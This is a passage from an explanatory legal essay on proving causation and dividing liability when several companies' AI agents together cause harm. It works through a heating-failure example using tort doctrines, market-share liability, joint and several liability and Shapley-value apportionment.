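| A | Alert a person when a call for heat fails | Only if someone would have restarted the boiler in time |
| Landlord | Fit a temperature alarm and name someone to respond | The same |
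| B | None, because the price was correct | The question doesn't arise |

A has a better defence here than it first appears. C's agent had an instruction to treat any load under 10% as idle, so it might have shut down the boiler even if A's agent had explained the low load. The missing alert has a similar problem. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a caretaker would have seen the alert and, if so, a 60% chance that they would have restarted the boiler before anyone was hurt. The chance that the alert would have prevented the injury is then

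0.80 × 0.60 = 48%

and the tenant's claim against A narrowly fails on that ground, even though each step was more likely than not.

Experts can test some of these alternatives. The UK taskforce expects them to run experiments, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes how they might examine the prompts and generate different scenarios to see how an AI reached its output. One such experiment would be a replay in which C's agent is given the reason the load was low.

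If C failed to keep the records needed for such a test, an English court may judge the tenant's evidence generously and C's critically, because C's own breach made proof difficult. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, cites *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) for this approach. In that case, a sailor's widow sued over his deafness, and his employer had failed to measure the noise on its ship. The taskforce suggests the same approach where a developer should have ensured that certain inputs were recorded but didn't. The tenant would still have to show that C had a duty to keep the missing record.

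### Either contribution was enough

The but-for test fails when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920), Jacob Anderson sued the railway after fires burned his property in northeastern Minnesota in October 1918. He presented evidence that a locomotive had started a fire in a nearby bog in August, and that it had smouldered there until it flared up the day his property burned. The railway argued that other fires, of unknown origin, were also heading for the property. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Anderson, holding that a railway whose fire merged with another was still liable if its own fire was a "material element" in the destruction.

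The American Law Institute later turned this into a general rule, section 27 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*. If each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Otherwise two careless people could both escape liability by arguing that the other's act would have caused the harm anyway.

In a variant of the heating case, C's agent carelessly shuts down the boiler just as A's agent, because of a careless setting, closes the valve that supplies hot water to the flats. Either event alone would have left the tenant without heat, so neither is a but-for cause. Section 27 nevertheless treats both as causes.

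The case is harder if only C was careless. Suppose A's agent closed the valve for a good reason, such as a leak. Section 27 still makes C's shutdown a factual cause, but what C should then pay is disputed. *Damages* (Sebok, 2024) reports that a draft of the Institute's rules on remedies takes no position. One principle is that wrongdoers should repair the harm their wrong causes, and another is that they shouldn't have to pay for a loss that was coming anyway. The drafters found the two evenly balanced. *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) warned that if the innocent cause barred recovery, a careless defendant could avoid liability despite clear evidence of wrongdoing.

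This dispute matters for AI agents because the other cause will often be another company's sound software. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (1927), in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, was willing to excuse a wrongdoer whose fire merged with one started by lightning, but not one whose fire merged with another of human origin. An agent that a company built and deployed is surely closer to a fire of human origin than to lightning. But the judges had in mind fires for which someone else could be held liable, and there may be no one liable for a valve that closed correctly.

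Timing can change who pays, so a clock that is ten minutes slow could affect the outcome. Suppose C's agent shuts down the boiler at 14:05, and an unrelated power cut that was nobody's fault would have stopped it at 18:00. Under the draft rules that Sebok describes, C would owe nothing for losses after 18:00 that the power cut would have caused anyway. But if somebody's negligence caused the power cut, C would remain responsible for those later losses too. Sebok finds this difference hard to justify, since the building would have been just as cold either way.

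When two parties both fail to act, each can also argue that the other's failure made its own irrelevant. Suppose A's agent sent no alert, and the landlord had named nobody to respond to one. A can say that an alert would have achieved nothing, and the landlord can say that a caretaker would have had no alert to answer. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), Alabama's Supreme Court accepted a car hire firm's similar argument that its bad brakes did not cause a crash if the driver never tried to use them. Chains of agents will probably produce many such pairs of failures, because one agent's safeguard often depends on another's. A court could treat them like the merged fires, so that neither company benefits from the other's carelessness, but scholars disagree about whether that is right.

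### Contributions that were enough only together

In July 2026 the UK taskforce used an example of two waste plants to illustrate material contribution, under which a party can be liable for adding appreciably to a harm even if it was not a but-for cause. One plant is run by people and the other by an AI system. As Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the example, both plants negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold.

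The but-for test and the merged-fires rule together cover the example with two plants. If either discharge alone would have left the river below the threshold, each plant was a but-for cause. If either alone would have crossed it, the merged-fires rule applies. Both fail only with a third plant. Suppose the threshold is 70 tonnes and three plants each discharge 40. One discharge is too little to cross the threshold and any two are enough, so no plant was necessary or sufficient.

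The sufficient-set test handles this case. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed the idea, and Richard Wright, an American law professor, developed it into a general test. An act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that existed at the time and were together sufficient for the harm. The first two plants discharged 80 tonnes between them, which was sufficient. Without the first plant's share it would not have been, so the first plant is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two.

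The *Restatement* reaches the same result in its comments on section 27, using the example of three people who each carelessly lean on a parked car until it rolls off a mountain, when any two of them would have been enough. The jury instruction in *Doull* is narrower because it covers only causes "each of which is sufficient without the other". None of the three plants fits that description, so all three would escape liability if the instruction were taken literally.

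English courts would use material contribution, but there is some doubt about when it applies. According to Mishcon de Reya, the doctrine applies when several parties have each breached a duty and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Mandagere likewise reads the taskforce as limiting it to multiple wrongdoers. Yet in the classic case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), part of the cause involved no breach of duty. A foundry worker developed lung disease from silica dust. Some came from grinders whose dust extraction his employer had failed to maintain, and the rest from a hammer whose dust nobody then knew how to prevent. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the grinders' dust had contributed materially. If that reasoning applied beyond diseases that build up gradually, it might help the tenant when only one company was careless.

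The thousand heating agents that overload the grid fit this pattern best. Suppose each moves 6 kW of demand to the same hour, for a total of 6,000 kW, and the local grid fails above 5,000 kW. Any 834 agents are enough to overload it, so no single agent was necessary. But each agent is a necessary member of some set of exactly 834, so the sufficient-set test counts all thousand as causes.

The UK Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021). Businesses had insured themselves against closures caused by disease nearby, and their insurers argued that the government would have closed the country in 2020 even without the local cases of COVID-19. The court held that each COVID-19 case was a cause of the national restrictions, although no single case was necessary or sufficient. It was interpreting insurance policies, so a court deciding a negligence claim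 would not have to follow it. In *Material contribution*, Holt (2026) considers using tests from injury law against polluters who damage the climate, but cautions that courts made those tests for problems of a "lesser magnitude".

In American law, Section 36 of the *Restatement* also excludes liability for a trivial contribution to a set like this, and 6 kW out of 6,000 is probably trivial. But the defendants would be companies, and a company can be responsible for many agents. If one builder designed 167 or more of the thousand, moving its agents' load to another hour would have kept the total under 5,000 kW, so that builder is an ordinary but-for cause. It could also have predicted that its own copies would act in step, which makes it easier to call the design careless. The overload is a problem for the sufficient-set test only if no builder has many agents on the same local grid.

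### A few careless defendants

Sometimes only one party caused the harm, but nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two men hunting quail with Charles Summers both fired in his direction, and birdshot hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. Each man was 50% likely to have caused the injury, just short of the usual standard of "more likely than not". The California Supreme Court held that because both men had been negligent towards Summers, each had to prove that he had not caused the injury. Neither could prove this, so both were liable.

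The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a draft of the volume on physical harm, sets out in section 28(b) when the burden of proof on causation shifts to the defendants. The claimant must sue everyone who might have caused the harm and prove that each acted wrongfully and exposed the claimant to a risk of harm, and that one or more of them caused it. It must also be unreasonable to expect the claimant to prove which of them did.

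Suppose the landlord's system had recruited two maintenance agents, one from C and one from a fourth company, D. Both carelessly ordered a shutdown, and the controller carried out whichever order came first without recording the sender. If the tenant sues both companies, under *Summers* each has to prove that the controller carried out the other's order. But if D's agent had a good reason for its order, *Summers* no longer applies. The tenant can again show only a 50% chance that C's order caused the shutdown, and so loses against C.

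*Summers* gives companies a good reason to keep signed records, because a company with a reliable log can clear itself, while the hunter who hadn't caused the injury had no way to do so. The *Summers* rule should seldom be needed when the logs are complete. Both hunters in that case were known to have been negligent, whereas the claimant in *Ybarra* couldn't show which of the hospital staff had been.

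### Market shares for agents that differ

*Summers* doesn't help when there are hundreds of possible culprits. Judith Sindell, the plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), blamed her bladder tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, many from the same formula, and she couldn't identify the maker of her mother's tablets. California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would be liable for damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made her mother's tablets.

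Forty companies might sell maintenance agents under their own names, all built from one template with the same careless rule about idle boilers. If the building's log recorded only the template's name, the tenant, much like Sindell, could not show whose agent caused the harm. Market share would be a reasonable way to estimate each company's responsibility, because every copy would carry the same danger.

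Most agents are not copies of one template. They run on different models with different instructions and tools, and a builder may change them several times a month. Suppose C supplies 30% of the local market and D supplies 70%. C's agents wrongly shut down boilers in 10 of every 10,000 buildings each winter, and D's do so in 1 of every 10,000. Across 10,000 buildings we would expect 3 wrongful shutdowns from C's agents and 0.7 from D's, so C's share of the danger is

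3 / (3 + 0.7) ≈ 81%

although its market share is 30%. With figures this clear, the tenant might not need *Sindell* at all, because C would be the more likely source by a wide margin. (Courts are often reluctant to decide who did something from statistics alone, however.)

Courts have had to decide how similar products must be for market-share liability, which divides damages among manufacturers by market share when the plaintiff cannot prove whose product caused the harm. In *Wheeler v. Raybestos-Manhattan* (1992), a California appeal court allowed it for brake pads that contained between 40% and 60% asbestos by weight. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected it for lead paint in *Skipworth v. Lead Industries Association* (1997), partly because different lead pigments were not equally dangerous. New York's highest court rejected it for handguns in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), noting that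 guns differ and that their makers marketed them in different ways. AI agents from unrelated companies look much more like the handguns than the brake pads.

It is also unclear how to measure market share for agents. If a builder had few customers but their agents handled thousands of jobs a day, its share of sales would understate its share of the risk. The number of boilers each version controlled on the day would be a better measure, if the companies recorded it. If the defect lay in a model that all the agents used, the tenant would know the source and could sue the model's developer.

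### Evidence of a higher risk and nothing more

Suppose the trace has vanished and the only question is whether C's agent or an ordinary breakdown stopped the boiler. Statistics may be enough. Courts in cases about toxic substances often use relative risk, the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If *R* is the relative risk, the usual estimate of the chance that the exposure caused a particular exposed person's harm is

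(*R* − 1) / *R*

The chance that an agent was responsible exceeds 50% only when *R* is greater than 2, and the 2005 *Restatement* draft reports that courts generally let a jury decide the case when it is. If buildings with C's agent go cold in 5 of every 10,000 winters and similar buildings without it in 2, then *R*, the ratio of the two rates, is 2.5 and the chance that C's agent was responsible is 60%. But if C's customers tend to have older boilers, the comparison is misleading and the true chance could be well under 50%.

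In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after inhaling asbestos while working for more than one employer. Doctors could not tell which employer's asbestos was responsible, so none of the claims could pass the but-for test. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a worker to show that an employer's breach of duty had materially increased the risk of the disease.

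The UK Supreme Court applied this exception in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), where a factory's asbestos had raised a woman's risk by 18% over the background level. With *R* at 1.18, the formula above gives a chance of about 15% that the factory caused her illness. *Fairchild* therefore allows claims that fall far short of the ordinary standard of proof, so English courts have kept it narrow.

In the heating case, *Fairchild* might matter if three companies' agents had each carelessly shut off the heat on a different night and the tenant then caught pneumonia. Doctors might be unable to say which night caused the illness, although each had raised the risk in the same way. But English courts have mostly confined *Fairchild* to asbestos, and they distinguish it from *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). In *Wilsher*, a premature baby lost his sight after doctors gave him too much oxygen,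 but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to treat the added risk as proof that the oxygen had caused his blindness. If the cold might have come from a careless agent, a pump failure or a frozen pipe, the tenant's case would look more like *Wilsher*.

According to Mandagere, the taskforce suggests that courts might relax the usual test where an AI's opacity makes it impossible to establish what would otherwise have happened. That seems premature for most harms caused by agents, because companies can record what their agents received and can often run them again, whereas nobody could have recorded which asbestos fibre started a tumour. Where a log is missing, courts would do better to use the generous approach to evidence in *Keefe*, which doesn't lower the standard for claims against companies that kept good records.

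### Another company's agent as an intervening cause

Even if the tenant proves factual causation, A can still argue that C's agent broke the chain of causation, because A's agent only sent a reading and another company's software then independently decided to shut down the boiler. Lawyers call such an event an intervening cause, and it can end the liability of whoever acted earlier.

Courts usually reject the argument that a later event broke the chain of causation if that event was foreseeable. In *Anderson*, the railway was liable even though a long drought and an extraordinary wind helped to spread the fire. Mandagere reports that the taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child, because a child's act doesn't usually break the chain even if it was deliberate. In *Haynes v Harwood* (1935), for example, a driver left a horse-drawn van unattended in a busy street, and the horses bolted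 when a boy threw a stone at them. The van's owner was liable to a policeman who was hurt while stopping them, because the risk of such mischief was what made it careless to leave the horses there.

The comparison needs some care when the agents come from different companies, because C, unlike a child, is a business with its own duty to be careful. But the reasoning in *Haynes* still applies. If A was careless because its agent sent bare readings to other agents likely to act on them, the danger that an agent would misread one is what made A careless, so A can't use the misreading as an excuse. A would have a much better argument if C's agent had ignored the reading and ordered the boiler removed for scrap.

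According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), the taskforce considers the AI's capabilities, its level of autonomy and how closely someone supervised it, or should have. A's agent recruited C's and could have checked its work, which makes the intervention harder to call unforeseeable. B is much further from the harm because two other companies' agents made decisions after its price signal. If those decisions were strange enough, B might not be liable for an injury even if its price error was careless.

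An attacker who hijacked C's agent would be more likely to break the chain of causation. Enyo Law reports that a developer or deployer is generally not liable for a bad actor's misuse of its AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* similarly says a developer may be liable if it created a "source of danger". A company that left its agent open to a well-known attack could therefore still be liable.

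Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would put responsibility further down the chain. He relies on promise theory, which models independent agents by what each one promises to do. In this theory, no agent can make promises for another, and a receiving agent can refuse what another offers. Burgess concludes that the receiver is responsible for what it accepts and does next. On this view, C's agent would be responsible for acting on the reading, and A's agent for accepting C's service.

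This is a sensible rule for engineers because it encourages every builder to check its inputs, but as a legal rule it would excuse senders too easily. C's agent could have rejected the reading, but it could not find out why the load was low, and A knew the reason. Negligence law can hold both companies responsible. Burgess himself expects that investigators will rarely find a single culprit and will more often have to accept a compromise between several agents.

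### When every agent was sound

All these doctrines help a claimant who can't prove causation in the usual way, but only if the claimant has already shown that somebody committed a legal wrong. For AI agents, this limit matters more than any of the doctrines' details.

| Doctrine | What the claimant must already have shown |
|---|---|
| But-for test | Fault or a defective product, for the defendant in question |
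| Merged fires | The same; the other cause may be innocent, but damages are then disputed |
| Material contribution | A breach of duty by each contributor, on the taskforce's account |
| *Summers* | Negligence by every defendant |
| *Sindell* | The same kind of defective product from every maker |
| *Fairchild* | A breach of duty that raised the risk |

The exceptions are fair only if this requirement is met. In *Summers*, the judges had to choose between an injured man and two people who had both carelessly shot towards him, and it seemed right for the careless people to bear the uncertainty. If both hunters had fired safely and a freak ricochet had hit Summers, there would have been no reason to shift the burden of proof to them. The same is true of A, B and C if all three designs were reasonable. Shifting the burden to them would amount to a new form of strict liability, which a court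 should not introduce as if it were a rule about causation.

The tests for but-for causes and sufficient sets could still be useful, because they describe how events are connected, whether or not anyone was careless. In *Anderson*, a Minnesota statute made railways liable for fires set by their engines however careful they had been, so Anderson only had to prove that a locomotive's fire had contributed. A legislature could do something similar for agents. The tenant in the original heating case could then easily prove causation, since all three agents' actions were necessary.

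Causation would be too easy to prove under a law that made every builder pay for any harm its agent helped to cause. B would be liable for a tenant's injury because it reported a correct price. The Minnesota statute avoided this problem by covering one obvious danger, fire from a locomotive, and did not make the coal merchant liable for selling the fuel.

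## Dividing the loss among the companies

Companies have a loss to divide only if more than one of them is liable for it, and in the heating case B would probably escape because its price was correct. To see how division works, suppose instead that B's agent carelessly reported a price ten times too high, that A and C were careless as well, and that each company's carelessness was a but-for cause of the tenant's $900,000 injury. A court has set the shares of responsibility at 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. B has since become insolvent and can pay nothing. (The café's $300,000 stays out of the sums, because the café probably has no claim.)

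### Injuries that nobody can split by cause

A court needs percentages only if it can't divide the loss by cause. If A's agent had burst a pipe over the tenant's furniture and C's agent had made the tenant ill, each company would pay for the damage its agent caused. An injury is indivisible when there is no reasonable way to tell which part each party caused. The tenant's actual injury is a clear example, because none of it would have happened if any one of the companies had been careful.

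American law leaves much of the work of dividing the loss to the defendants. Under the *Restatement*, as Lando and Schweizer (2021) interpret it in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, the claimant has to prove that a company's negligence caused some of the damage. The company then has to produce evidence for dividing the damage. If it can't, the court treats the company as having caused all of it.

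Courts can divide a loss using quite rough evidence. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), two railways had leased part of a polluted site to a chemical distributor. The trial judge noted that the railways owned 19% of the site, that the distributor had used their land for 45% of the time it operated, and that two chemicals spilled there made up about two-thirds of the contamination. Multiplying the three figures gives about 6%. The judge increased this by half to allow for error and made the railways pay 9%, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision.

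That case arose under the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up contaminated land. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests it as a model for AI. When one company supplies training data, a second trains the model, a third adapts it and a fourth deploys it, a victim can hardly prove what each contributed, so the paper proposes putting the burden of proof on the companies. The same reasoning applies to agents, because the companies hold the agents' logs.

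### What the tenant can collect

Under several liability, each company owes the tenant only its own share. A pays $450,000 and C pays $180,000, so the tenant receives $630,000 and never collects the $270,000 that B owes. If nobody can trace an agent's owner and the court assigns that owner a share, the tenant loses that share too.

Under joint and several liability, the tenant can collect the whole $900,000 from A, from C, or partly from each. The companies then settle up through contribution, a claim by a party that has paid the victim against others liable for the same harm. They also have to absorb B's share. A and C hold 70 of the 100 points of responsibility, so if they split it in proportion, they end up with

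A: 50/70 × $900,000 ≈ $642,900

C: 20/70 × $900,000 ≈ $257,100

Under a proportional split of B's share, A pays about $192,900 more than its own share and C about $77,100 more. An equal split would cost them $135,000 each, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that proportional splits are much more common in American law. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court raised two solvent parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. A victim who was partly at fault may also have to bear part of an insolvent party's share. In *Ambriz v. Kress* (1983), the victim, a driver who was 20% at fault, took on twice as much of that share as a defendant who was 10% at fault.

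The usual hybrid rule makes a company liable for the whole loss only if its share reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. With a share of exactly 50%, A would be liable for the whole loss under the first threshold but only half of it under the second.

| Rule | A bears | C bears | Tenant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $450,000 | $180,000 | $630,000 |
| Joint and several liability, B's share reallocated | about $642,900 | about $257,100 | $900,000 |
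| Hybrid, threshold of 50% | $720,000 | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| Hybrid, threshold of 51% | $450,000 | $180,000 | $630,000 |

### Which rule the American states use

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's survey last updated in June 2026, counts seven states with pure joint and several liability, including Massachusetts and Virginia. Fourteen have pure several liability, including Florida and Georgia. The other 29, including California, New York and Texas, have a hybrid system.

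These labels are only a rough guide. The survey lists Connecticut under pure several liability, but Nguyen and colleagues cite a Connecticut statute that spreads an uncollectible share among the remaining parties. California's hybrid depends on the type of loss instead of a threshold. It applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and several liability to noneconomic losses, such as pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the tenant's loss were economic, the tenant would receive that in full plus 70% of the remaining $300,000, or $810,000.

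Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions on 14 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires courts hearing certain discrimination claims to divide fault between the developers and deployers of an AI system according to their relative fault. It covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 and creates no new joint and several liability.

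It wouldn't apply to a cold building, but one of its provisions is relevant to agents that choose their own partners. A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a similar rule applied to the heating case, C could say that it had never heard of the landlord. The landlord could answer that C advertised its agent's skills on the agent's card so that other agents would hire it, which looks a lot like marketing.

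### Settling up between the companies

Contribution is supposed to make the tenant's choice of defendant irrelevant in the end. If the tenant collects everything from C, C can recover about $642,900 from A. But C has to pay the $900,000 first and bear the risk that A runs out of money too, which could be serious for a small builder.

Not every state allows this. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer report that Alabama generally bars contribution between wrongdoers unless they have a valid indemnity agreement, so C could bear the entire loss there despite being only a fifth responsible. Other states follow a uniform act, last revised in 1955, that divides the loss equally among the liable parties regardless of fault. C's share would then be $300,000 instead of $180,000, before any adjustment for B's insolvency.

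English courts generally apply joint and several liability to indivisible harm. The UK Parliament's *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* lets anyone liable for damage claim a contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, even if one is liable in contract and the other in negligence. The landlord could therefore pay the tenant under the lease and claim a contribution from C for carelessness. The court awards whatever contribution is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility, from nothing to the full amount. If the victim agreed to cap a party's liability before the harm, the cap also limits that party's contribution, though most questions about caps belong to contract law.

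A company that settles in good faith can claim contribution under the Act without proving that it was liable, as long as it would have been liable if the facts the victim alleged were true. A could therefore pay the tenant early and seek contribution from C later. In a 2025 High Court case published by The National Archives, a worker who had fallen through a hole on a building site accepted a subcontractor's settlement offer. The subcontractor then sought contribution from the main contractor's insurers. The trial judge put 20% of the fault on the worker and split the rest equally between the two firms.

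The "same damage" requirement matters when one failure has several victims. If A had to compensate the café for lost trade, it couldn't claim contribution from a company liable only for the tenant's injury.

### The European rules

When the European Union's directive makes more than one company liable for the same damage, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable. If B's price feed, A's agent and C's agent were all defective, the tenant could collect the full amount from A or C. Under Article 13, A and C could reduce what they owe only by showing that the tenant, or someone the tenant was responsible for, was at fault. Showing that a third party also contributed, such as a landlord who ignored a temperature alarm, wouldn't reduce it. If every liable company were insolvent, Article 8 would allow, but not require, a member state to compensate the tenant through a special scheme.

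The company that pays can pursue the others under Article 14, but the directive leaves each company's share to national law. Under an exception in Article 12, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can't recover from that firm if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. If B were a ten-person start-up with such a waiver from A, A could have to bear B's share even though B was solvent. A waiver is less likely if A's agent found B's agent during the job, unless the online terms included one.

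National law may also have to divide a loss when nobody was careless. In a preface to Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), the economist Bruno Deffains describes the French approach. Parties at fault share the loss according to how serious their faults were and what causal roles they played. If no party was at fault, the parties share the loss according to their causal roles or, failing that, equally. The second rule is unusually helpful for emergent harm, although a judge still has to decide how to compare causal roles when every agent's action was necessary.

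### The Shapley value

One way to measure a causal role comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a method for dividing what a group achieves together. *Fair Division by Contribution* (2026) defines a member's Shapley value as the average amount it adds when the members join in a random order. To divide a harm, let *v*(*S*) be the loss that a group *S* of careless companies would have caused without the others. Company *i*'s share is the average, over every possible order, of

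*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)

where *S* contains the companies that come before *i*.

When all three companies are necessary, the loss jumps from zero to $900,000 as soon as the last one joins. Each company comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its share is $900,000 × 2/6 = $300,000.

The shares differ if part of the harm needed only two companies. Suppose that the wrong price and the lowered heat would have made the tenant mildly ill by themselves, at a cost of $300,000, and that C's shutdown raised the loss to $900,000. Any other pair, or any company alone, would have caused no harm. The six orders give these amounts, in thousands of dollars:

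| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| B, A, C | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 350 | 350 | 200 |

A and B each pay $350,000, and C pays $200,000. C pays less because A and B could have caused some of the harm without C.

The Shapley value has a strong claim to fairness. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) sets three requirements for dividing blame within a group. The shares must add up to the total, members who contribute the same must get the same share, and a member whose contributions rise must not get a smaller share. The economist H. Peyton Young showed in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three.

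But the formula measures only causation. In the original heating case, a calculation based on the agents' actions would charge B $300,000 for reporting a correct price. A court would avoid this by including only companies that were already liable, but even then the formula doesn't account for whether a company made a small slip or was grossly careless.

Ferey and Dehez deal with this by weighting the companies. They argue that the weighted Shapley value matches the *Restatement*'s two steps, in which a court first divides the loss by causation as far as it can and then divides each part by responsibility. In the variant above, the first $300,000 belongs to A and B, and the other $600,000 to all three. With weights of 50, 30 and 20, the calculation is:

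- A pays 5/8 of the first part and 50% of the second, or $187,500 + $300,000 = $487,500.
- B pays 3/8 and 30%, or $112,500 + $180,000 = $292,500.
- C pays only 20% of the second part, which is $120,000.

This seems better than either the plain Shapley value or the court's percentages applied to the whole loss. It doesn't charge C for an illness that A and B would have caused anyway, and it accounts for how badly each company behaved. A judge or jury still has to set the weights.

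### Degree of responsibility

Another measure comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*. An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

1 / (*N* + 1)

where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action. Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six votes was decisive, so *N* is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all eleven, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

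The degrees need not add up to one, because each measures separately how close one action was to being decisive. In the heating case, every company's action was decisive, so each has a degree of 1 and the total is 3. When the thousand heating agents overload a grid that can carry only 833 of them, 166 would have to stay off it before any other agent's action became decisive. Each agent's degree is therefore 1/167, and the total is about 6.

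To turn these degrees into payments, a court would have to divide each degree by their sum to get each company's share of the loss. In the heating case, each company would pay $300,000, the same as under the Shapley value. Each would also pay $300,000 in the variant where A and B could have caused a milder illness, because the full $900,000 loss still depended on all three. The degree of responsibility treats harm as either happening or not, so it is poorly suited to dividing a loss that came in stages.

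Chockler and Halpern's idea of degree of blame is closer to what courts care about. It is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. If ten marksmen fire and only one unknown rifle holds a live bullet, the one who fired the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court could also use the beliefs a careful person would have had. Suppose a careful builder in C's position would have seen a 1 in 20 chance that a shutdown would leave someone cold, and a careful builder in B's position would have seen a 1 in 10,000 chance that its price would do so. C's degree of blame would be 0.05 and B's would be 0.0001, even though they were equally necessary to the harm.

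### The data the formulas need

*How to share joint liability* bases its Shapley calculation on "potential damage", the monetary value of the harm that each subset of parties would have caused. Three companies form seven subsets, and twenty form 1,048,575. The calculation can be much simpler in special cases. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) has a shortcut for losses that spread through a network. The shortcut gives more weight to parties that appear on many of the paths the loss could take, especially short ones. The thousand heating agents are identical, so each gets one thousandth of the loss without a long calculation.

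For a short chain, experts could work out what would have happened if each group of companies in turn had acted carefully. They would also have to estimate the cost of injuries that never happened, such as the illness the tenant would have suffered if the heat had stayed low but on. Calculating the degree of responsibility requires fewer of these estimates, but it still requires an agreed model of which agents' actions the outcome depended on. Yao argues that interaction logs could give courts a principled basis for dividing fault. Courts can at least use the logs to rule out some answers, for example by establishing that C's agent would have shut down the boiler even without the wrong price.

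### How courts choose percentages

Courts generally use judgement instead of a formula. Under the *Restatement*, American juries should consider how risky each party's conduct was, including whether it knew of the danger, and how strong the causal connection was between that conduct and the harm. English judges give most weight to causal responsibility and only limited weight to other factors, according to *Assessing contribution*, a Litigation Letter note on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK International* (2005).

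This flexibility lets a court charge A more for a bad design than B for a typing error, but the resulting numbers can be arbitrary. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where a company's AI system had contributed to harm. At first the participants could assign some of the fault to the system, and 36% of those whose answers passed the study's checks did so at least once. The researchers then told them that only people and companies could bear fault. Three participants who had first assigned 40% to the company and 15% to its system now assigned the company 55%, 47% and 30%. For the tenant's injury, the difference between the highest and lowest of these shares would be $225,000.

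In 71 of 97 answers that had blamed the software, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company that deployed it. Part of this shift came from rescaling the remaining shares to add up to 100%, but in 26 of the 95 answers that allowed the comparison, the shift was larger than rescaling would explain. Users usually have less money than companies, so in a state with several liability this could leave victims with unpaid shares. Each case in the study had only one AI company, and nobody seems to know how jurors would divide blame among three.

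Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Nevada and Oregon keep the same rule for toxic spills. The researchers also tested whether jurors would change their findings to get around a rule they disliked. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a liability threshold after the researchers explained it, compared with 3 of 131 from people who hadn't heard of it. One participant raised a company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which the company became liable for everything.

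In the heating case, their proposal would give the tenant the missing $270,000. Making A cover most of that is fairly easy to justify, since A's agent chose B's and could have checked whether B was insured. C was less able to protect itself because it had no say in whether B was involved. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the rule would burden smaller companies, but think that stronger incentives for care would justify that burden.

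### Why dividing the loss weakens the incentive for care

How the loss is divided also affects how careful the companies are beforehand. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that when nobody can observe the individual efforts of a team's members, no set of shares that adds up to exactly what the team produces gives every member the right incentive. The same is true of dividing a loss among companies when nobody can observe how careful each one was.

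Suppose a company pays a fraction *s* of each extra dollar of loss. By the Learned Hand test, a precaution that costs *c* and averts *d* of expected harm is worth taking if *d* is greater than *c*. The company gains from it only if *s* × *d* is greater than *c*. The two conditions are equivalent for every precaution only if *s* is 1, so each of the three companies would have to pay the whole of every extra dollar. Together they would then pay three dollars for each extra dollar of loss, which is impossible if their payments must add up to the loss.

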